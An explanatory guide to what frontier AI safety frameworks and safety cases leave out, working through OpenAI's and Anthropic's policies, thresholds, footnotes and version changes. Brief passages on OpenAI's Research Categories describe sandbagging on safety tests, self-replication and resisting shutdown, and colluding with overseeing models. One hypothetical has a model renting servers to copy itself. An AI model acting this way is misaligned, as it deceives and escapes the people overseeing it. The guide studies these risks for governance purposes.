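# What frontier AI safety frameworks and safety cases leave out, and how to judge it

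## What frameworks and safety cases are, and how a risk ends up outside them

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, test for and limit the most severe risks of its most capable ("frontier") models. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a single system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Neither kind of document covers everything that can go wrong with a model, and the company that builds the model mostly decides which risks to include.

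The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, found that most frameworks concentrate on three kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour, including models that act against human intentions or automate AI research. A minority of frameworks also cover risks such as unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation.

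### Where frameworks came from, and how many there are

METR, a research organisation that studies how to measure dangerous abilities in AI models, proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, and OpenAI published a beta version of its own later that year. METR's first comparison of these policies, in August 2024, covered three.

By then many more companies had promised one. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen developers signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four others joined later. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France, so they did not promise a framework for all risks.

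METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also counts twelve. METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists the signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two of the twenty signatories are IBM, which had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

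The figure of twelve is for the end of 2025, and there is reason to expect more, because a California law has required large frontier developers to publish a framework since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Frameworks also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from February 2026 or later, so any statement about what a framework leaves out needs a version number.

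### From threat model to decision

A framework has five linked parts. The first is a threat model, which describes how an AI model could lead to a particular harm. For a biological weapon, analysts ask who might try to make one, which steps currently defeat such people, and which of those steps a model could help with. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes working backward from an imagined catastrophe to the model and forward from the model's abilities to what somebody might do with them.

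Developers use the threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers required safeguards. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths. OpenAI sets one threshold at the point where a model meaningfully helps novices (people with only a basic technical background) create known biological or chemical threats.

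Then the developer must test whether its model has reached that level. Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, included uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps novices with a task, and tests of how much of the work of acquiring a pathogen the model could automate. If a model has reached the threshold, or the developer cannot rule out that it has, the developer must put safeguards in place. These usually combine protection for the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone who steals them has the model) with limits on what users can get out of it.

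The last step is a decision to release the model, hold it back or stop developing it. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between a capability threshold, which marks the ability that could enable extreme harm if the developer added no safeguards, and a risk threshold, which marks the level of risk at which the developer may go ahead with safeguards in place. A developer can therefore release a model that is over the capability threshold. In 2025, several developers released models with stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

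Everything in this chain depends on the threat model. If nobody writes one for a given harm, the developer sets no threshold for it, runs no test, requires no safeguard, and does not consider the harm when deciding on release.

A framework can also list a harm but miss it at a later stage, because thresholds usually measure what a model can do, and some harms require no particular ability. For example, a model can rank job applicants unfairly without being very capable. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue that capability-based criteria are poorly suited to fundamental rights risks in general, because a model's performance alone does not reveal them.

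### How a safety case differs

A framework is a standing rule that a company writes for models that do not exist yet. A safety case concerns a single system and is written once that system's capabilities and uses are known. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, frameworks commonly require developers to evaluate a model's capabilities before adding safeguards, and afterwards to produce either an analysis of the remaining risk or a safety case.

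A safety case supports a single main claim by breaking it into smaller claims and giving evidence for each. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the method, presents its example as a diagram with a top-level goal, subgoals, and the evidence for each subgoal. In an invented example, the main claim might be that customers of a certain chat service cannot get serious help from the model in making a nerve agent. The smaller claims would be that the filters catch nearly all such requests, that staff notice and ban people who keep trying, and that the filters cannot be switched off from outside. The evidence would be the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system.

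If all of this holds, it shows only that the top claim is true. The invented case doesn't address a thief who copies the weights or an employee who works with an unfiltered version. If the developer gives the model a new tool or replaces the filters, the evidence describes the earlier system, and the case may no longer hold. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* says earlier work offers a valuable way of thinking about deployment risks, but calls for attention to a system's capabilities throughout its life.

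Teams that write a safety case to satisfy a framework probably tend to take their list of harms from that framework, so any harm the framework omits will also be missing from the case.

### Four ways for a known harm to drop out

The scope of a framework or safety case is the set of harms, models, stages of development and settings it covers. The document addresses a harm only if it covers that kind of harm and the model, stage and setting in which the harm arises.

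Most arguments about scope are about which harms to cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says existing frameworks put less emphasis on some prominent risks, including unlawful surveillance and sexual images of real people made with AI without their consent. No list of covered threats in METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks names either risk.

Rules that cover only some models can leave out a harm even if every list of risks includes it. California's law counts a model as a frontier model only if training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). A specialised biology model that needed a hundredth of that computation is outside the definition, however useful it might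 be to somebody designing a pathogen. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) would include such a model, because it defines frontier AI by capability, in general or specialised fields, and sets no fixed amount of computation.

A risk can also fall outside a framework because of when it arises. Amazon commits not to publicly deploy a model that exceeds a critical threshold without appropriate safeguards. Suppose such a model is very good at breaking into computer systems, and Amazon's engineers work with it for three months before launch. A break-in during those months is the same harm that the threshold exists to prevent, but on its own, the commitment about public deployment does not cover it.

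The setting is harder to pin down, because much of what a model can do depends on what people connect it to. A developer might test a chat assistant and find that it cannot carry out a fraud from start to finish. A customer then connects the assistant to an email account, a phone line and a payment system. The combined system may well be able to commit the fraud, but nobody has tested it. Ziosi and colleagues report that when developers define the scope of their risk management, they have no standard way to list such dependencies or decide who is responsible for which part. The researchers expect blind spots where one company's system joins another's.

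### Explicit and implicit exclusions

An explicit exclusion is a harm or situation that the text says it does not cover. For example, the World Internet Conference report, though not a company framework, acknowledges that military uses of AI bring serious risks but states that it does not examine them. Readers then know what is missing and can ask whether the reason for leaving it out is a good one.

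An implicit exclusion is a harm or situation that the text does not rule out but that none of its categories, tests or claims covers. For example, a framework might list only biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. If a model gradually persuaded large numbers of people to give up medical treatment, the framework would neither exclude that harm explicitly nor test for it. Because the framework gives no reason for the omission, readers can't tell whether the company considered the harm and dismissed it or never considered it.

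Some risks are only partly covered. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment, but without the same commitments as the other capabilities. A comparison table can't show whether a framework rules a risk out or just doesn't mention it. METR's table, for instance, has no entry for automated AI research under Meta, so a reader has to check the text of Meta's framework to find out which is the case.

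### Why there has to be a boundary

No developer could cover every risk in a safety framework or safety case. As the Frontier Model Forum observes, a nuclear power station has one clearly defined use, while a frontier model is a general-purpose technology, so the list of harms people might do with it is open-ended. Each threat model also takes expert consultation, forecasting studies and sometimes simulated crises. Developers have to limit what they commit to as well, because one that promised to withhold a model over any harm at all would never release one.

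The Forum's members therefore reserve frameworks for risks with four features. The model must add marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing tools already make possible. The harm must be severe and large in scale, and there must be a credible pathway to it. The harm must also be able to happen quickly or be impossible to reverse. The Forum adds that many developers have broader policies for other risks, and that a framework supplements them.

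None of these features measures the total harm a risk causes. A fraud that takes £100 from each of ten million people costs a billion pounds, but no single loss is severe, and the fraud may happen slowly enough for the authorities to react. A harm can also fail the marginal-risk test because people can already cause it easily with other tools, and such a harm may be widespread.

The limited evidence available suggests that a harm's omission from a framework doesn't indicate whether the harm is large or small. In its report, the World Internet Conference judges that misuse and crime, including fraud, and the spread of false and synthetic content already do substantial harm. It finds limited real-world exposure to catastrophic risks, for which the evidence comes mainly from capability tests and expert opinion. These judgments are qualitative, without numerical thresholds, and the crime category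 includes cyberattacks, which most frameworks do cover. The conference also rates the present harm from slower social effects, such as those on employment and education, as limited but growing.

Four kinds of exclusion need separate treatment because a reader has to look for each in a different place. The first is harm below the severity threshold, which is the amount of death, injury or damage a harm must be able to cause before a framework counts it. The second is structural and societal effects, which arise from the way many people and institutions use AI rather than from any single misuse or failure. The third is internal deployment, the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, whether or not the developer releases it to the public. The fourth is downstream modification, which includes any changes the developer or others make after the main assessment, such as further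 training or new tools. These changes can leave people using a model quite different from the one the developer tested.

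## Finding what a framework leaves out

A reader can find most of what a framework leaves out by checking six things in order: how the developer defines harm, which criteria a risk must meet, which models the framework covers, when the developer's duties begin, what the footnotes add, and what has changed since the previous version. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is good for practice because OpenAI publishes its criteria and anyone can apply them to a new case.

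### Getting the right text

It isn't always obvious which document is in force. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The new text does not seem to have appeared by mid-November. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated the company's Astra model "Critical" in cybersecurity under the existing framework and linked to the announcement of version 2. On 5 November OpenAI used the same scale to rate GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. So version 2, dated 15 April 2025, still appears to be the text to read.

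OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) offers little guidance on the Critical level, which Astra reached. It instructs the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update. The company's post on Astra has a section on the safeguards required for critical capabilities, so readers have to look outside the framework to learn what OpenAI now requires of such a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes other changes to the company's practice, including safety cases and a safety review each time a model advances from research to internal use to release.

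OpenAI also has a second framework, the undated *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties. This document is OpenAI's official framework under California's law and also serves as the public summary called for in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, while in the Frontier Governance Framework it lists cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Someone who reads only one of them could easily conclude that OpenAI ignores a risk it addresses in the other.

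### How the developer defines harm

A framework's definition of harm excludes more risks than any other part of it, and the definition may not be in the main text. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" in a footnote on the first page as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Those figures count deaths, grave injuries and money. A wrongful arrest or a rigged election would qualify only if it led to deaths or enormous losses. A reader concerned about a particular harm should therefore check whether the framework's units can measure it. If they can't, the harm won't qualify, however much of it occurs.

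Small differences in wording change which harms a definition covers. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI introduces its figures with "we mean", which makes the definition closed. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI defines systemic risk as foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, "including" those that pass a much lower figure for deaths or losses from a single incident. "Including" leaves room for other kinds of harm, and OpenAI also lists campaigns that undermine democratic processes. But the figure applies only to "a single incident", so it leaves out losses spread across many incidents, such as ten thousand small thefts.

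### What a risk must satisfy to get in

Once a harm fits the definition, the developer still has to decide whether to test for it. OpenAI calls the capabilities it watches most closely Tracked Categories. It measures them at every deployment the framework covers, sets capability thresholds for them, and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses one. OpenAI treats a capability as a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

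1. **Plausible:** it is possible to identify a causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI enables.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** at least one plausible threat model in the area leads to severe harm, as the footnote defines it.
4. **Net new:** without frontier AI, nobody can currently bring about the outcome as described, including at that scale, at that cost or by that kind of actor. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of the baseline.
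5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the severe harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or the harm is inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy it.

A risk has to meet all five, so failing one is enough to keep it out.

Help with a known biological weapon, such as anthrax, meets the criteria. The pathway is easy to describe, and OpenAI's tests follow it through five stages: having the idea, acquiring the agent, growing it, formulating it and releasing it. A successful attack could kill thousands of people, and nobody can recall an agent once it is in the air. The risk counts as "net new", even though governments made such weapons long before AI, because that criterion depends on the kind of actor. OpenAI is concerned about novices, who could not have made the weapon with the tools of 2021 but might manage it with a capable model.

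Help with nuclear weapons does not meet OpenAI's criteria, although the harm would be severe and a small group having a working bomb would be new. OpenAI doesn't name the criterion that nuclear risk fails, but its explanation suggests measurability. The expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, and OpenAI concludes that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. It also mentions physical barriers such as access to fissile material, which affect plausibility because a model can explain a design but can't supply the uranium. The reasons nuclear weapons have no threshold are therefore unrelated to how many people they would kill. OpenAI does say that it builds safeguards against high-risk questions about making weapons and tests whether its models refuse them.

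OpenAI doesn't discuss fraud in the framework, so readers have to apply the criteria themselves. Suppose a gang uses a model to hold a million phone calls at once, each in the cloned voice of the victim's relative. This is plausible. It is also roughly measurable, because researchers could test how well a model runs a scam, though they would struggle to predict total losses from the score. The main problem is severity. A fraud that takes a billion pounds causes at most about a hundredth of the damage that OpenAI's definition requires. Fraud could reach that threshold only if someone added up many such campaigns over several years, and OpenAI doesn't say whether to do that. Fraud probably also fails the fifth criterion, because although each victim feels the loss at once, the total builds slowly enough for banks to block payments and refund customers.

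Whether mass fraud is net new is open to argument, because the answer depends on how narrowly someone describes the outcome. People have always committed fraud without AI, but a million simultaneous, personalised frauds at almost no cost would be new. Similarly, a biological attack is not new unless the description specifies that a novice carried it out. OpenAI's wording allows such narrow descriptions, so it is worth trying the criterion with both a broad and a narrow one before accepting that it rules a harm out.

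The criteria also leave a good deal to judgement. OpenAI justifies tracking AI self-improvement by arguing that a hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. The severe harm would be indirect, coming through later, more capable models that escape adequate oversight. That may well be a good reason to track self-improvement, but the risk is hard to express in deaths or dollars. Even when OpenAI finds that a capability presents a real risk of severe harm, it writes that it "may decide" to monitor that capability.

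OpenAI credits Meta's framework with informing the five criteria, so a reader of Meta's text should look out for similar ones.

### Risks that OpenAI acknowledges but gives no threshold

OpenAI moved nuclear risk to a second list in the Preparedness Framework, the Research Categories, which are capabilities that do not meet the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI says a capability might be there either because it needs more research before anyone can measure it rigorously, or because it causes no direct harm itself but could weaken the safeguards against other risks.

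There are five Research Categories. Besides nuclear and radiological weapons, they are:

- **Long-range autonomy**, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.
- **Sandbagging**, which means behaving differently in a safety test from how the model behaves in real conditions, so that the test result is misleading.
- **Autonomous replication and adaptation**, the ability to survive, make copies of itself, resist shutdown and acquire the resources to keep running.
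- **Undermining safeguards**, for example by colluding with the models that are supposed to oversee it.

OpenAI commits to developing threat models for each of its Research Categories, working on better tests, and publishing summaries of its findings where feasible. It sets no High or Critical level for them. The Tracked Categories table has a column of safeguard guidelines, many of which begin with "require". The corresponding column in the Research Categories table is headed "Potential response".

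To see the difference, suppose testers find a model that can earn money online, rent servers and copy itself onto them, but that is below the High level in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. OpenAI's potential response is to make autonomous replication a Tracked Category, but OpenAI doesn't say what finding would trigger that step. Until the category is added, the model has crossed no threshold in version 2. The company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that oversees the framework, could recommend a change but isn't required to.

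Some Research Categories carry additional requirements once a model reaches High or Critical in any Tracked Category. The listed response for long-range autonomy is to require a report on safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against human intentions. The response for undermining safeguards is to require that the argument for the model's safety still works if the model tries to subvert its controls. Both requirements now apply to Astra.

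So a Research Category is a partial exclusion. Listing a risk there is better than not mentioning it, but it can also be a demotion. OpenAI used to track a single category called Model Autonomy, which it split up in version 2. It kept self-improvement as a Tracked Category and moved the other parts to the research list because it considered their threat models not yet mature enough.

A framework can also name a risk without setting a threshold for it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists CBRN as a risk category and defines three capability tiers for it, but none of them mentions a nuclear or radiological threat. OpenAI says in the accompanying text that it will continue to research those threat models. The tiers for loss of control are "exploratory" except where they concern self-improvement, and harmful manipulation has no tiers at all. A reader who finds a risk in a framework's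 list should therefore check that it has a threshold.

### Which models the framework covers

OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses the risk. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release, and agents that are a substantial advance, even if only its staff use them. They also include existing models whose conditions of use have changed significantly and, in some cases, modified versions.

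This rule depends on the list of risks, because thresholds exist only for the three Tracked Categories. For example, a small model that imitates voices perfectly and can do little else has no threshold to reach. Unless OpenAI regards it as a frontier model, the framework doesn't apply to it, however much damage it might do. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model, and OpenAI's leadership appoints that group's members.

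OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses legal definitions instead. It covers frontier models as California defines them, based on the amount of computation used in training, and general-purpose models with systemic risk as the EU's AI Act defines them. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on such legal limits.

Together, the two rules leave a gap that neither document shows alone. Suppose OpenAI released an efficient model that was very persuasive but that neither legal definition covered. The Frontier Governance Framework would not apply. The Preparedness Framework might apply, but OpenAI excludes persuasion from it. Neither framework would then require OpenAI to consider whether people could use the model for mass manipulation, even though one of them lists that risk. Other OpenAI policies might deal with this case, but similar gaps can appear wherever a company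 has several documents with different scopes.

### When the duties begin

A framework can cover a risk and a model and still require nothing for months. Readers can tell when its requirements apply from the phrases "before deployment", "before external deployment" and "during development".

In version 2, a High model needs appropriate security controls while OpenAI is developing it, but needs the other safeguards only before deployment. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon is at the High level, so the requirement for safeguards against misuse applies before external deployment.

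The duties also vary by category, so a general statement about "High models" can mislead. For cybersecurity at the High level, OpenAI requires security controls, safeguards against misuse for external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. For self-improvement at the same level, the table lists only security controls. A reader should look up the entry for the particular risk and level, then note when the developer first has to act.

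### What the footnotes add

Anthropic used a footnote to exclude a class of attackers from a security standard. Its policy at the time relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that grew stricter as models became more capable. The ASL-3 Security Standard specified how well Anthropic had to protect third-level models from theft. Many other safeguards depend on preventing theft, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring.

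Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard. Version 2.2, issued that day, amended the footnote to exclude both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders (Anthropic 2026, version history).

The new exclusion is much broader, although Anthropic described the change as a "minor revision". The old wording excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state, while the new wording excludes insiders who are either. The standard therefore doesn't cover a skilled engineer who copies the weights to sell them to a rival, or an ordinary employee whom a foreign intelligence service is blackmailing. Anthropic could meet the standard without being able to stop either of them.

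The footnote removed a commitment to withstand a type of attacker, but some of Anthropic's defences against insiders may have stayed unchanged. In October 2024 the company had published plans for this level of security, which it called non-binding. They included a programme against insider threats, approval by more than one person for access to the weights, and simulated attacks by insiders.

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI says it designs its security practices to protect against external and internal adversaries. It excludes no type of insider, which makes its text look stronger than Anthropic's on this point, but it doesn't say how capable an adversary those practices have to withstand. Readers can at least see from Anthropic's footnote what Anthropic isn't promising. When a company includes no such footnote, it may be promising more, or it may just be vaguer.

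OpenAI's first Tracked Category is "Biological and Chemical", and the company says it will build safeguards against both kinds of threat. But in a footnote, it says that it prioritizes biological tests because biological threats are potentially more severe, and that it uses the results as indicators for the whole category. A model that was unusually good at the chemistry of nerve agents but mediocre at biology might therefore not register as High. This is a narrow, implicit exclusion that readers could not find from the list of categories.

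### What has changed since the previous version

Some exclusions leave no trace in the current text, because the developer made them by deleting something. Only the previous version will show them.

OpenAI's original *Preparedness Framework*, published as a beta in 2023, had five key elements. One was tracking the level of catastrophic risk through evaluations. Another was a continuing search for "unknown unknowns", meaning categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified.

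That process does not appear in version 2, and none of the twelve entries in OpenAI's changelog mentions its removal. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned readers not to rely on the changelog because it is incomplete.

Some of the process's function may survive. In version 2, OpenAI describes a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on its own research and on outside experts, and says it will update the Tracked Categories when it learns significant new information. OpenAI can therefore still add a new danger if someone brings it evidence, but it no longer commits to looking for new dangers itself. That is a loss for anyone worried about implicit exclusions, because the deleted process was aimed at risks that no existing category covered.

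The changelog does mention another deletion. The 2023 framework graded risks as Low, Medium, High or Critical, and version 2 keeps only High and Critical. OpenAI explains that it removed the lower grades because they "were not operationally involved" in its work under the framework. But Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a medium risk. The Medium grade therefore seems to have had an operational role, since it marked the limit for release.

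Still, the change may have loosened the rule less than it appears. Under the old system, OpenAI scored models before and after adding safeguards and applied the limit to the second score, so it could release a very capable model if safeguards brought the score down to Medium. Under version 2, OpenAI can release a High model if its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. The company calls its former method of repeating the capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed" and says it now assesses each safeguard more thoroughly. Fortune found experts divided over the new version as a whole, with some praising its clearer risk categories and stronger emphasis on emerging threats and others having concerns.

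The clearer loss is that the framework, with two grades instead of four, no longer has a name for a model halfway to High. Under the old scale, the public could see a model move from Low to Medium and know it was getting closer to High. The Frontier Governance Framework brings back something similar. Its upper two tiers for cyber offence and CBRN closely follow the wording of High and Critical, and it has a tier below them.

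OpenAI was more open about its other exclusions. It says in the changelog that it will handle persuasion outside the framework and is moving nuclear and radiological capabilities to the research list. But the changelog omits another deletion, so the safest way to find what was removed is to search the new version for each risk and commitment in the old one.

Anthropic makes versions of its policy easier to compare by publishing redlines, which are copies with the changes marked. Its version history lists redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for version 3.0, which Anthropic calls a comprehensive rewrite. The largest change is therefore the hardest to trace, though outside accounts can help. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached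 the next level. In its notes on version 3.1, Anthropic says that it remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it to, which is much weaker than a commitment to pause.

A category can also keep its name while its threshold changes. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research so much that two years of progress fit into one. In version 3.1, the company explained that this meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. Researchers could work twice as fast without doubling progress if they still had to wait for the same computers. Anthropic says the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance. That may be true of what it had always intended, but a reader who took the earlier wording to mean researchers' productivity would have expected the safeguards to apply sooner.

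Thresholds have continued to change. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3 of its policy. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, list updated thresholds for both those weapons and the automation of AI research. Either change could have made the policy cover more or less than before, and a reader who compared only category names would have missed both.

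### The frameworks in force at OpenAI and Anthropic

The table applies these checks to OpenAI's two frameworks and to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic revises the policy often, so there may be a newer version. The table omits the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI because they may have changed since California's law took effect. METR's index of frameworks is a good place to look for the current ones.

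| Framework | Risk categories | Covered models | Stated exclusions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | With thresholds: biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement. Without thresholds: the five Research Categories | New or updated deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, including every frontier model planned for release | Persuasion; any harm below the definition of severe harm |
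| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (undated) | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Models that meet the definitions in California's law or the EU's AI Act, once deployed externally and in some cases internally | No tiers for manipulation; nuclear and radiological threat models still in development |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Include misalignment in high-stakes settings; automation of AI research; novel chemical and biological weapons | All deployed models, through Risk Reports; the August 2026 report also has notes on unreleased models | Limited to catastrophic risks; the August 2026 report lists considerations outside the scope of its misalignment assessment |

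## Whether the reasons given for an exclusion hold

Developers give five general reasons for what their frameworks leave out. They say that attention should go to the most severe risks, that a risk nobody can measure cannot trigger a rule, and that a risk that exists without AI is not theirs to solve. They also say that one company cannot lower a risk that depends on all of them, and that their other policies deal with the rest. Each reason is good in some cases, but a company could use these reasons to leave out almost anything, so a reviewer needs a way to test each one.

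### Attention should go to the most severe risks

OpenAI says in the footnote defining severe harm that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude".

There is a good argument for this. Most industries learned safety from their accidents. If a bank's chatbot gives customers bad advice, the bank can compensate them and fix the chatbot. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) points out that some harms from frontier AI could be irreversible or global. A company can't learn to prevent those by trial and error, so if it has a limited number of specialists, it makes sense to assign them to those harms.

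However, the magnitude of a risk depends on how likely the harm is as well as how bad it would be. Suppose a model creates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $500 billion cyberattack, and also adds $2 billion a year to fraud losses. The attack would cost $500 million a year on average, a quarter of the added fraud losses, yet only the attack meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A developer could reply that averages are a poor guide when a single event might cripple an economy. That's reasonable, but it is a different argument from saying that larger risks get more attention.

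To test the reason for an exclusion, a reviewer can ask how likely the developer thinks the covered harm is, how much damage it expects from the excluded one, and over what period it adds up that damage. At the moment a reviewer will find few answers, because Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies they assessed published probability or severity scores for the risks it had identified. The companies may still have their priorities right, but readers have to take that on trust.

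The argument also assumes that work on smaller harms takes resources away from work on larger ones. Sometimes it does, but fraud investigators can't run virology tests, so a fraud threshold wouldn't necessarily take staff from the biology team. It would, however, lengthen the list of things that can stop a release, and executives may take a longer list less seriously. A harm's lower severity is therefore a better reason to give it a lighter rule than to give it none.

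### A risk that nobody can measure cannot trigger a rule

If nobody can tell whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the rule attached to that threshold either never applies or applies whenever someone feels uneasy. Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, leaves out nuclear and radiological risks and self-replicating AI for this reason. It considers studies of these risks "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency", according to Stelling and colleagues. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic gave a similar reason for leaving out models' capacity to be highly persuasive, which it called "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments".

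Measurement is difficult even in biology, which developers test heavily. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. The company then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

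But Anthropic put the stricter safeguards in place because it couldn't tell whether its models had crossed the threshold. An uncertain measurement can therefore trigger a rule, provided the company decides beforehand to treat uncertainty as if the threshold had been crossed. Similarly, if a model deliberately underperforms in safety tests, one of OpenAI's potential responses is to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

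The difficulty of measuring a risk can justify leaving it out for a while, but hardly for good, and only if the developer is working to make it measurable. Without that work, the reasoning is circular, because a developer that leaves out a risk for lack of a test then has no rule requiring it to build one. A reviewer should look for a written threat model, tests in development, someone responsible for them, a deadline, and a stated finding that would bring the risk into the framework.

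OpenAI's promised work on its Research Categories passes part of this test, and the company's Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews of the findings. But OpenAI sets no dates and mostly doesn't say what finding would change a category's status. Anthropic's March 2025 statement on persuasion was weaker. Anthropic said it was "actively consulting experts", but not what the experts were working on or when they might finish.

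Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reject that statement altogether. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI, published their critique, but they speak only for themselves. They argue that Anthropic could have justified leaving out persuasion by showing that its chance of causing a catastrophe was below some stated percentage, but that saying nobody understands the capability gives no reason to think the chance is low. They also see an inconsistency, because the same policy called for a "compelling case" that no threat model Anthropic had left unevaluated carried substantial risk.

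A developer might reply that any such percentage would be a guess. Collman and colleagues accept this, but argue that a published guess is better than none because other people can criticise it and the company can revise it. They cite NASA, which they say frequently publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would halt. This is a strong answer for an identified risk, such as persuasion, because experts could at least give a range and explain it. It is less convincing for dangers nobody has thought of, which Collman and colleagues also want companies to quantify, because it isn't clear what evidence such an estimate could use.

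Some developers have the opposite problem of using a threshold that is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of harm. In its August 2025 framework, xAI required its model to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared several 2025 frameworks and noted that xAI hadn't connected these limits to any particular threat scenario or safeguard.

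### A risk that exists without AI is not theirs to solve

A developer can only control what its own model adds to a risk. If any university library has a book explaining a technique, a model that refuses to explain it will hinder students but prevent little misuse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports this reasoning for risks that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for risks that AI creates, such as a system acting outside human control. For the first kind, it recommends basing thresholds on the increase in risk that AI causes and stating that increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

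Choosing a baseline for measuring the increase is difficult. A company could compare its new model with a world that has no AI, with the AI systems people use today, or with only its competitors' systems. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers choose different baselines, and warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which the baseline keeps moving and the total risk rises unnoticed.

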